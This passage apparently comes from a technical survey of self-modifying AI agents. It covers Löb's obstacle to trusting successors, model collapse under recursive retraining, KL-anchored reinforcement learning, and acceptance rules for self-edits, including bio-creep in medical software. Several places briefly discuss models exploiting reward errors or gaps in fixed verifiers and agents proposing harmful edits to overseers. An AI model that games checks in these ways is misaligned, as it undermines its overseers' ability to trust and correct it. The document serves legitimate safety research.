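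Engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no method works for all programs. Many self-modifications need only such proofs. For example, an agent can replace a sorting routine after proving that the new one always gives the same output, without making any claim about its own logic. Schmidhuber's machine could make such changes indefinitely under his relaxed target theorem, which requires only that a rewrite be no worse than the current code.

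Changes to how the agent reasons are harder to justify. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good. To prove in general that they are, the machine would have to prove that its own target theorems are true, and Löb's theorem rules out that kind of proof.

### Counting down

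An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be the standard axioms for whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic. T₁ contains those axioms and, for every statement φ in the language of arithmetic, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on:

$$T_{n+1}=T_n+\{\Box_{T_n}\varphi\to\varphi\;\text{ for every }\varphi\}$$

An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T₀. The chain stops there because T₀ has no axiom that lets an agent trust proofs in T₀. An agent that starts in Tₖ can approve at most k successive changes of this kind.

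The agent loses one level with each change that requires it to trust the successor's reasoning, whether the change is a small adjustment to how the successor searches for proofs or a complete redesign. The agent's behaviour needn't get worse, since each approved successor provably serves G. A successor in a weaker system may be able to prove fewer actions safe, but ordinary facts about programs rarely need anything stronger than T₀. The loss would probably first show when the agent tried to change itself again.

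A designer can make k as large as they like, or start the agent in a system that combines all the finite levels. An agent in the combined system can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick that level at the first change, and the countdown starts from there. An agent at the bottom level may be able to go a little further by using only some of its axioms. For example, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. Each such step still leads to a weaker system.

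### Why the agent can't go in a circle

In some of the earlier cases, a chain that returned to its starting point lost much less than one that kept going. Here the agent can't justify the return. Suppose two consistent systems S and T both include basic arithmetic, and each proves that the other is consistent. Then S can reason as follows:

1. T proves that S is consistent. S can confirm this by checking T's proof.
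2. If S were inconsistent, T could find the contradiction by calculation and would prove that S is inconsistent.
3. T would then prove both that S is consistent and that it isn't, so T would be inconsistent.
4. But T is consistent, as S has proved. Therefore S is consistent.

S has now proved its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A longer loop fails for the same reason. If S proves T consistent, T proves U consistent and U proves S consistent, the same steps let T prove S consistent, which reduces the loop to S and T.

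The argument applies to successors because trusting a system's proofs means accepting that the system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that a disastrous action is safe. So if an agent knows that some action is disastrous and can prove that its successor's system will never prove that action safe, the agent has proved the system consistent.

An outside overseer can still restore a copy of the original agent with all k levels intact, although the agent at a lower level can't prove that the restoration is safe. The lower-level agent may also return to its old behaviour or memories without regaining any levels, because the countdown applies only to its logic.

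### Ways around the obstacle and what they cost

The simplest way around the problem is a built-in rule that allows any successor with the same proof system and the same safety requirement. The chain of successors can then continue indefinitely, but the agent cannot prove that the rule it follows is safe. The rule also prevents later versions from adopting a stronger logic.

Herreshoff's construction, called Marcello's waterfall, lets the descent continue forever. System n has an axiom that system n + 1 is sound unless one of the first n candidate proofs derives a contradiction from set theory. If set theory is consistent, each system can check those n proofs by calculation and conclude that the next system is sound. But an agent that relies on this construction can put off a task forever. Suppose it has to press a button at some point. It can prove that its successor will either press the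 button or leave it to a later version that will, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. This is the procrastination paradox, in which consistent systems prove the false statement that the button will be pressed.

The systems avoid that falsehood if each one proves only that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough to trust a proof that something never happens, because a counterexample could be confirmed by calculation, which would make the system that gave the proof inconsistent. It isn't enough for a proof that something will eventually happen.

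Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric approach uses a single system for the whole chain. It adds to arithmetic an unspecified whole number κ, with axioms of the form

$$\kappa>0\;\to\;\big(\Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi(\kappa)\to\varphi(\kappa-1)\big)$$

In other words, whatever the system proves about κ is true of the number one below it. These axioms hold for every value of κ. When κ is 0, they are trivially true, so everything the system proves about κ is true of 0. The axioms are therefore true when κ is 1, so everything the system proves about κ is also true of 1, and so on.

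Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that no harm will occur in the next κ steps. Its successor starts one step later and follows the same rule. If the successor acts, it has proved that the κ steps after its start are harmless, and the present agent can conclude from this that the first κ − 1 of them are. The present agent itself checks the step before the successor starts, which makes κ steps in all. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and no version loses any logical strength.

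However, the agent never gets an unconditional guarantee, because it can't prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, its system would prove its own soundness and, by Löb's theorem, be inconsistent. If κ is 0, a guarantee of no harm in the next κ steps covers no steps. Someone outside the system who accepts the axioms for every κ can conclude that the chain is safe for any number of steps, but the agent can't draw that conclusion itself.

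*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) changes what it means to trust a judgement by adding a predicate for what an agent may assert. This works when one agent has to accept another's judgement about a particular action. Self-modification is harder because the agent has to endorse in advance every judgement its successor might make. The paper proposes letting the successor think but not act. For a program that edits itself, this could mean that some parts of the code are off limits.

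*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science. If sentences can refer to themselves, three principles are enough to produce the obstacle: the agent accepts what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes every theorem of its logic. The paper offers two logics that avoid the obstacle. Any such logic has to restrict self-reference or at least one of the three principles, so the agent gives up some of its ability to reason about itself.

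### Trust without proof

An agent that assigns probabilities may not need proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2013, Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. It avoids contradiction because its estimates of those probabilities can be arbitrarily precise but never exact. No real computer could run it.

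Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to all its other options. A self-modification fixes a later choice in advance, but the agent expects to choose at least as well when the time comes, so it gains nothing by modifying itself. To expect this, it only has to know how it makes decisions, not what it will choose.

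The theorem relies on strong assumptions. A self-modification can change only one later response and cannot trigger another self-modification, so the theorem doesn't cover chains in which one change forces the next. The environment must not reward or punish the agent for how it thinks, and the agent's separate choices must fit together well. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues liken this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results sketches and expect some limits on self-modification to remain in more realistic versions, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change.

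*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes, relaxes the assumption about foresight. If the agent's estimate can fall short by up to ε, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. The error carries over without growing, but according to the notes, this doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its design. Errors could still add up over a chain of decisions unless they shrink quickly enough from one to the next.

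*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a procedure that revises its estimates in response to arguments weaker than proof. Such a procedure might trust itself, in that it would change its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but the paper says that investigating the idea properly would require a much clearer account of how the procedure would work.

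### Changes that escape the countdown

An agent can still change itself after the countdown runs out, but it can't justify those changes. An agent that doesn't require proof, for example because it relies on statistical tests, can go on changing itself indefinitely. So can an agent that proves only facts it can check by running a program for a fixed time, because it doesn't have to trust its successor's reasoning and so uses up no levels.

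Moser and colleagues show how such a chain can go wrong. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for a benchmark with a time limit, so its benchmark score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but wrong on another. After five updates, the benchmark score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. A gate that required proof of a higher benchmark score would have accepted every update, since each proof would be correct. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in this example.

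## Models retrained on their own output

The agents in the previous section change only when they can justify the change. A language model trained on text from an earlier version has no such safeguard, and it may lose some of the information the earlier version contained. Each round of retraining is one step in a modification chain. The loss is the content that can't be recovered, which we can measure as the drop in mutual information between the model and the original data over the chain. How much survives depends mainly on whether later generations still have access to something outside the chain, such as the original data or a stored copy of the original model.

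### Why copying can't restore information

Suppose each generation sees only what the previous one produced. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) puts the condition this way: given the current training data, later models do not depend on any earlier data. Let X be the original, Y a later generation and Z one that comes after Y. The data processing inequality then states that

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

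To prove this, split the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

The second term on the left is zero because X can affect Z only through Y. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y).

For example, if each generation copies a long string of random bits from the previous generation, flipping each bit with probability 0.05, then after n generations a bit differs from the original with probability (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/2.

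| Generation | Chance that a bit is wrong | Information left, in bits per original bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

The first generation loses 0.29 bits and the tenth only 0.02. Later generations each lose about 19% of the remaining information. The total loss can never exceed one bit per original bit, but only because a loss of that size leaves no information.

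A bit that flips twice has its original value again. After ten generations, 67% of the bits match the original, and about one in nine of those matching bits has flipped and flipped back. These restored bits don't help anyone reconstruct the original, because nothing in the tenth copy shows which bits they are.

If every generation also copies from the original, the inequality no longer implies a decline. Each generation has at least 0.71 bits of information per original bit, however long the chain is. It can have more if it combines several copies. A majority vote over three independent copies of the original gets only 0.7% of the bits wrong, which leaves 0.94 bits of information per original bit.

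### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues made this kind of loss widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024; preprint 2023). They tested language models, image generators and simple statistical models. Each generation in these experiments trained on the same number of samples, all from the previous model, according to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024). The models got worse from one generation to the next, a process now called model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data.

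*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that rare content is especially vulnerable because generated data tends not to contain it. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text out of a thousand and each model trains on a sample of a thousand texts. The phrase has a 37% chance of being missing from a given sample. If it is missing, a model that reproduces the sample's frequencies exactly will never use the phrase, and neither will any of its successors. Real language models give some probability to phrases they haven't seen, so they lose rare phrases less abruptly.

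Common features can disappear too, but they take longer. Suppose half of all texts have happy endings, and each generation trains on 100 texts written by the one before. The expected share of happy endings stays at one half, but the actual share changes randomly from one generation to the next. If p is the share, the average of p(1 − p), a measure of variety, falls by 1% per generation, so it halves after 69 generations. Eventually either every text has a happy ending or none does, and after that the share can't change.

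### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested what happens when earlier data is kept. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each trained model generated a new collection of the same size. The new stories replaced the old ones in one version of the experiment, and were added to all the earlier stories, including the originals, in the other. A new model was then trained from scratch on the resulting collection.

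When generated stories replaced the earlier data, the models' error on test stories rose with each generation. When the generated stories were added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell. Adding stories also gives later models more data, so the researchers also tested replacement collections that grew at the same rate but contained only generated stories. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

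The results for other kinds of data were less uniform. When data accumulated, a model of molecular shapes kept roughly the same error over eight generations. A model that generated faces still got worse, but much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. Its later faces varied in features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

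They explain the difference with linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each generation adds T examples whose inputs are the same every time. The outputs come from the previous model plus random noise with variance σ². If data replace each other, the expected squared error after n generations, not counting noise in the test data, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

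If they accumulate, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The constant π²/6 is about 1.64. Suppose σ² is 1 and there are 10 inputs and 111 examples per generation, which gives the first model an error of 0.10. The middle column of the table shows what happens if each generation trains only on examples from the latest model, but has as many examples as it would with accumulation.

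| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.164 |

The distance stays bounded because the model changes in ever smaller, independent steps, not because the original data pulls it back towards the truth. At generation n, the original examples are only one part in n of the training set, and the formulas imply that each new model equals the previous one plus 1/n of the latest noise. The total path length grows without limit because the sum of 1/n diverges. But since the steps go in independent directions, the average squared distance between the start and end points is the sum of the steps' average squared lengths, which stays bounded because the sum of 1/n² is finite. The summed Pinsker bound from the first section doesn't reflect this,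 because it adds the lengths of the steps as though they all pointed the same way.

With accumulation, the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first but still has 63% more error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the accumulated synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. It also describes an alternative that combines the original data with output from only the latest model. This avoids collapse as long as the synthetic share is small.

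### When the outside signal fades

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that collapse is unavoidable for AI that improves itself without outside help. In his model, a fraction αₜ of the training data at generation t comes from outside and the rest from the latest model:

$$P'_t=\alpha_t P+(1-\alpha_t)Q_t$$

The next model is the one that best fits, by KL divergence, a mixture of the real data distribution P and the current model's own distribution Qₜ. Zenil identifies two ways in which this chain of models degenerates.

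One effect is entropy decay. If α is zero, each generation trains on a finite sample, and the model is flexible enough to fit that sample too closely, variety falls on average from one generation to the next. Under Zenil's theorem, each generation loses at least a fixed positive amount of entropy. This can't continue forever if the list of possible outputs is finite, because entropy can't fall below zero. In the example of the happy endings, the loss gets smaller as the texts become more alike.

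The other is variance amplification. Training errors shift the model's average output a little in each generation, and outside data pulls it back. If αₜ shrinks to zero, the pull fades and the average drifts like a random walk. If each generation adds an error with variance σ², the variance of the drift grows by σ² per generation without outside data. With a constant share α, it levels off at σ²/(α(2 − α)), which is 5.3σ² if 10% of the data comes from outside and about 50σ² if 1% does. A small but steady share limits the loss, though not necessarily to a low level. Zenil also proves that a constant share brings the model all the way back to the real distribution, but only for an ideal model that makes no errors.

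A vanishing share of outside data is not enough by itself to cause collapse. When data accumulates, the share of original data also shrinks to zero, but the error stays bounded. Zenil's result differs because it assumes that all synthetic data comes from the latest model and that each generation's error stays the same size. With accumulation, most synthetic data comes from earlier models, and each new error has less effect as the dataset grows.

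Zenil also uses the data processing inequality to argue that a closed loop can't make a model more intelligent. The inequality shows only that the model can't gain information about the real data. A large number's prime factors contain no information that isn't already in the number, but they are far more useful to someone who needs them. A model might similarly get better at using the information it already has.

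The argument about self-improving AI also depends on the claim that a more autonomous system relies less on outside signals. But a system can become independent of people and still get feedback from its environment, which Zenil counts as an outside signal. An AI that runs its own experiments therefore needn't meet the condition for collapse.

### What a verifier can add

Developers often filter generated data before they train on it. The filter brings in information if the verifier, meaning the program or person that does the filtering, knows something about the original that the latest model doesn't. Let V stand for what the verifier knows. The data processing inequality then becomes

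$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)+I(X;V\mid Y)$$

The extra term is the most the verifier can contribute. It is zero if the verifier only repeats the latest model's own judgement.

Suppose the copied bits in the earlier example come in groups of eight that always contain an even number of ones. A verifier can check this rule but has no access to the original bits. It rejects every copied group with an odd number of ones, and the model copies that group again until it passes. This catches any single wrong bit but misses a pair of them. An accepted group is a perfect copy 93% of the time, compared with 66% without the verifier. The chance that a group survives ten generations without any error rises from under 2% to 47%. The verifier greatly slows the loss but doesn't stop it, because it has only one bit of information about each group.

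A mistaken verifier can do harm. If the original has an even number of ones and the verifier requires an odd number, it rejects every perfect copy and accepts only damaged copies.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses filtered retraining in linear regression and finds a trade-off between bias and variance. Filtering can improve the model in the short term, depending on how much synthetic data there is, how biased the verifier is and how strictly it selects.

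Zenil accepts that a model can improve itself when an outside program, such as a game engine or a compiler, reliably checks its output. He doubts that such verifiers exist for language or for reasoning about the physical world. He thinks a verifier that is itself a trained model will collapse too, and that a model will tend to exploit the gaps in a simple fixed test. The objection about collapse holds if the verifier keeps learning from the outputs it checks. A frozen verifier wouldn't degrade, although the model could still learn to exploit its mistakes.

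### Anchoring to a model

Developers can also tie a model to an earlier model instead of to the original data, using the KL penalty described earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the quantity that training then maximizes as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Developers use the penalty to try to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward. They estimate it for each token (a word or part of a word) from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

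Penalizing KL divergence from a fixed reference model limits the total change, however long training lasts. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the objective is reward minus β times the KL divergence. If a model does at least as well as the reference on this objective, its penalty can't exceed its gain in reward, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most 1/β. With β = 10, this limit is 0.1 nats, and the average total variation distance on the training prompts is at most about 0.22. With β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, which allows almost any change.

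Some developers use no anchor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that in 2025 the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule determines the reward.

### Predicting what a model forgets

The penalty applies only to the prompts the model is training on, but training can also damage abilities that those prompts don't use. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that how much the model changes on the new task is still a good predictor of the damage elsewhere.

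Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from another source. The researchers repeated this with dozens of training settings, then tested the models on unrelated tasks. Among models equally skilled at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had kept much more of their earlier ability.

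To study forgetting, researchers built a smaller experiment in which they could train models to completion. They trained a simple network to classify pictures of clothes and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then continued training it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognized clothes. The KL divergence between the original and retrained models on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Total variation distance explained 80%, and changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%. In their experiments with language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

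The divergence that best predicted forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), which is large when the retrained model assigns low probability to outputs the original model often produces. The usual training penalty reverses the order, using KL(π‖π₀). The order made little difference in the digit experiment, where the reversed divergence still explained 93% of the variance in forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the smaller amount of forgetting under reinforcement learning to the model learning from its own answers. This shifts probability towards the good answers it already gives, while supervised fine-tuning may pull it towards answers it would rarely have given. To test this, they worked out which correct labels for the digits would require the least change from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

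Self-generated data therefore has opposite effects in the two settings. In model collapse, a new model learns everything from its predecessor's output, so it cannot recover whatever is missing from that sample. In reinforcement learning, the model starts from its existing weights and uses its own output only to adjust them, while the reward adds outside information.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a less clear relationship between divergence and forgetting. It estimated KL divergence from 100 examples per comparison, across several models, methods and datasets. The correlation with the loss on other tasks was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. In some comparisons, a larger divergence didn't go with more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they can't explain how a larger divergence disrupts earlier knowledge and don't know whether the pattern holds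 in the largest models.

Their experiments cover single rounds of training rather than chains. In theory, reinforcement learning finds the successful policy closest to its starting point, but each later round starts from the retrained model. An overseer who wants to predict forgetting over a whole chain should therefore measure the divergence from the original model. Adding up the divergences of the separate rounds could greatly underestimate that divergence, as in the example at the start.

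### Moving the anchor

Resetting the reference to a recent copy of the model loosens this limit. Training for i rounds with resets has the same effect as making the penalty i times weaker, so the limit on KL divergence from the original model rises from 1/β to i/β.

*Gradient Regularization* tested whether resets help. The researchers trained four models to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model, standing in for human judges, compared the results with reference summaries. They ran a second experiment on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, with a language model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

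| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
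| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets greatly helped three of the four summarizing models but not the fourth. On the instructions, they made little difference or did harm. The win rates cover only the task each model trained on, so they don't show what the models forgot.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer a theoretical reason for resets. They study how often a model gives the best possible answer, because a model can't learn from good answers it never produces. In a case they construct, the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training with a fixed reference, or with none, at first makes that answer exponentially rare, even though the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. The penalty for departing from the reference doesn't prevent this, because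 a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly perfect model is too weak to protect the best answer.

With resets, the model can change a lot over many rounds even if each round has a strong penalty. Suppose the penalty strength is 1, the model initially gives the best answer with probability one in six, and every round reaches its optimum. The average reward is then within 0.1 of the maximum after 18 rounds.

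Real training only approximates each optimum, and the errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that the errors do little harm if the KL divergence of each round's result from its optimum is small enough. The permitted divergence shrinks slightly faster than 1/T², where T is the planned number of rounds. In the example, the proof requires 25 rounds, each within about a millionth of a nat of its optimum. For at least three quarters of prompts, every model in the chain then gives a best answer at least half as often as the original did. This requirement limits only the errors, not how far the reward can move the model from the original.

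The guarantee protects only the highest-reward answers. In the same example, the odds of an answer whose reward is 0.5 lower, relative to the best answer, fall in every round and are down by a factor of about 8,000 after 18 rounds. If valuable answers receive lower rewards than others, the chain discards them. If every round reached its optimum, anyone who knew the reward, the penalty strength and the number of rounds could undo the reweighting and recover the original probabilities. With a trained model, this stops working once the training errors are larger than the tiny probabilities that remain.

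## Rules that accept or reject each self-edit

Retraining can degrade a model because nobody checks whether a new version is good enough to replace the old one. Under an acceptance rule, the agent or its overseer tests each proposed edit and adopts it only if it passes. Proof is the strictest test, but most rules rely on measured performance, and measurements can be wrong.

Testing every edit can bound the loss over a whole chain of edits, but only if the rule limits the total loss and the total chance of error, not just those of each edit. A rule that guarantees such a bound also rejects many good edits.

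### Small tolerances and small errors

Suppose a rule accepts any edit that leaves the agent at most 1% worse than its predecessor. After fifty edits, the agent may have only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of its original performance. More accurate measurement would not prevent this loss, because every edit obeys the rule.

Tests can also pass harmful edits by mistake. Suppose each test does so 5% of the time. If the agent proposes fifty harmful edits and the errors are independent, the chance that it adopts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An agent that can generate proposals with little compute can keep trying, and each additional harmful proposal raises this chance.

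If a rule rejects any version that performs more than 1% worse than the original, the agent keeps at least 99% of its original performance however many edits it makes. But an agent that has doubled its performance could lose the whole gain without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the best one so far would protect the gain too, as long as the measurements are accurate.

Alternatively, the tolerance can shrink with each edit. If the agent may lose at most 1% on the first edit, 0.5% on the second, 0.25% on the third and so on, the total loss stays below 2%.

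The same approach works for test errors. If the t-th test wrongly passes a harmful edit with probability at most 0.03/t², these probabilities add up to less than 5% over any number of tests. The chance of at least one such error can't exceed that sum, whether or not the errors are independent. For the hundredth test, the permitted error probability is three in a million. To detect a real improvement of a given size 80% of the time, the hundredth test needs nearly five times as much data as a test with a 5% error rate.

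### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug regulators faced this problem before anyone tested self-modifying agents. A company can get a new drug approved by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the previous one, treatment can slowly get worse, which biostatisticians call bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* whether the same could happen to diagnostic programs that keep learning after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers deploy updates without a new review if each update passed a procedure agreed in advance. Software is much easier to change than a drug, so the procedure might require many more tests.

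Their definition of an acceptable update allows for several measures of accuracy. The new version must not be worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin on any measure, and it must be better on at least one. For a program that detects a disease, the measures might be sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

This definition permits creep even without measurement error. Feng and colleagues give figures of 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity for a device that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. If the margin is one percentage point, an update that raises sensitivity by 0.1 points and lowers specificity by 1 is acceptable, and so is one that does the reverse. Together they lower each measure by 0.9 points. After twenty updates alternating between the two, sensitivity would be down to 78% and specificity to 80%.

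Feng and colleagues considered two simple policies, one that compares every update with the first approved version and one that compares it with the currently approved version. The fixed comparison may suit a program that starts out very accurate, but it gives the manufacturer no reason to keep later improvements. The moving comparison encourages improvement but allows creep, in which small losses accumulate over successive updates. Both policies use the same error rate for every test, so neither limits the total number of mistakes.

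In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without such a limit. Feng and colleagues then designed two policies that control errors over the whole sequence. Both are based on alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of a budget of permitted error and a successful test restores some of it. The policies controlled bio-creep without much reducing the number of good updates that passed. Each version is tested only on data collected after it was proposed, so a manufacturer can't tune an update to the data used to judge it.

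Feng and colleagues note that drug companies have sometimes changed products to extend a patent or to make comparison harder for competitors, so they assume the manufacturer may propose any change, including a harmful one. An overseer of a self-modifying agent would be wise to assume the same about the agent.

Their guarantees assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) stresses this limitation and looks for policies that still control errors when the data shifts over time. An agent working in a changing environment would need such a policy, because an edit that passed an earlier test may do badly on later problems.

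### A limit on what the agent can become

An acceptance rule can also restrict which models the agent may turn into. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, which they later retitled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that rewrites itself can still learn reliably from data. They divide the agent into five parts that it might change:

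- the learning algorithm, including its step sizes and when it stops
- the representation, which determines the set of models the agent can choose from
- the architecture, such as the depth and wiring of a network
- the substrate, meaning the kind of machine it runs on
- the metacognitive part, which selects and approves the changes

Their main result concerns capacity, which they measure by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of models can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules "flag the patient if the reading is above k" has a VC dimension of 1. With one patient, k can be set to give either answer, but with two patients whose readings differ, no k flags only the patient with the lower reading.

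Low capacity makes learning reliable because a model from a small family can't fit the training data by chance. If the family's VC dimension, a measure of its capacity, is finite, then some fixed number of examples is enough for the agent to come close to the best model in the family with high probability, whatever the distribution of the data. No such number exists if the VC dimension is infinite. Wang and colleagues apply this to self-modification by pooling all the models that the agent could reach through edits its rule would accept. The guarantee holds if and only if the pool's VC dimension is finite.

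An earlier version of the theorem limited the capacity of each family the agent might adopt, but this is not enough by itself. A family that contains one fixed table of answers has a VC dimension of 0. If the agent can switch to any such table after seeing the data, it can match any labels, so the pool has infinite capacity. For the same reason, a cap on the number of parameters in each version may not limit the pool's capacity.

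The theorem shows how an agent can lose its ability to learn through edits that all look beneficial. Suppose the agent's score rewards a good fit to its present data and adds a bonus for capacity. It can always raise this score with an edit that adds one unit of capacity and fits the data no worse. After t such edits, its capacity has grown by at least t, and it can keep making them indefinitely. Requiring a proof that each edit raises the score would not protect this agent, because every edit does raise it.

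A bonus for capacity is an odd thing to build into an agent, but Wang and colleagues point out that any rule that lets capacity grow without limit leads to the same result.

They propose a rule with two gates. An edit passes the first if it lowers the error on a set of validation examples by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which validation error can differ from true error for any model in the permitted pool, and τ is a safety margin. The edit passes the second gate if the new model stays within a pool whose capacity is at most K. Writing R for true error and R̂ for validation error, the first gate ensures that

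$$R(\text{new})\le\hat R(\text{new})+\varepsilon\le\hat R(\text{old})-\varepsilon-\tau\le R(\text{old})-\tau$$

Every accepted edit therefore lowers the true error by at least τ, so no loss can accumulate. This also limits how many edits the agent can accept. If it starts with an error of 30%, the best model in the pool has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, it can accept at most 20 edits.

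Test errors don't accumulate either, because ε covers every model in the pool at once, so a single small chance of failure applies to the entire chain. The agent can reuse the same validation examples, as long as it fixed the pool and the thresholds before seeing the examples.

The drawback is that ε can be large. It is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of validation examples and δ the permitted chance of failure. If the constant of proportionality is 1, K is 100 and δ is 5%, then 10,000 examples give an ε of about 0.10. An edit would have to lower the error by more than 20 percentage points to pass. With a million examples, it would still need 2 points.

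Testing each proposal on 10,000 fresh examples would lower the improvement required to accept it. With the shrinking error rates described earlier, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a threshold of about 5 points at the hundredth proposal, but by then the agent has used a million examples.

The rule has other limits. It guarantees only that the last version will be close to the best in the family the agent ended up with, not that the agent will find the best model in the pool. It also doesn't limit how much behaviour changes, since two models with equal error rates can be wrong about entirely different cases.

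For changes to the learning algorithm, Wang and colleagues suggest capping M, the sum of all step sizes during training. This is close to a limit on path length. The corresponding bound on the gap between training error and true error is proportional to

$$\frac{M e^{\beta M}}{m}$$

where m is the number of training examples and β describes how quickly the slope of the error can change. An agent that wanders away and comes back uses up this budget as fast as one that keeps going. Because of the exponential, doubling M more than doubles the bound.

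Changing the substrate can affect what the agent can learn even when capacity stays the same. Moving to a computer whose memory can't grow can make even the simple threshold rules unlearnable, although their VC dimension is still 1. A faster computer of the same kind doesn't change what the agent can learn.

The original version of the paper includes small experiments, which the latest version leaves out. One agent kept enlarging its family of models and ended with a test loss of 0.409. Another used the two gates, accepted a few early edits and then stopped changing, with a test loss of 0.350, which is 14% lower. The paper gives the difference as 17% because it uses the smaller loss as the base.

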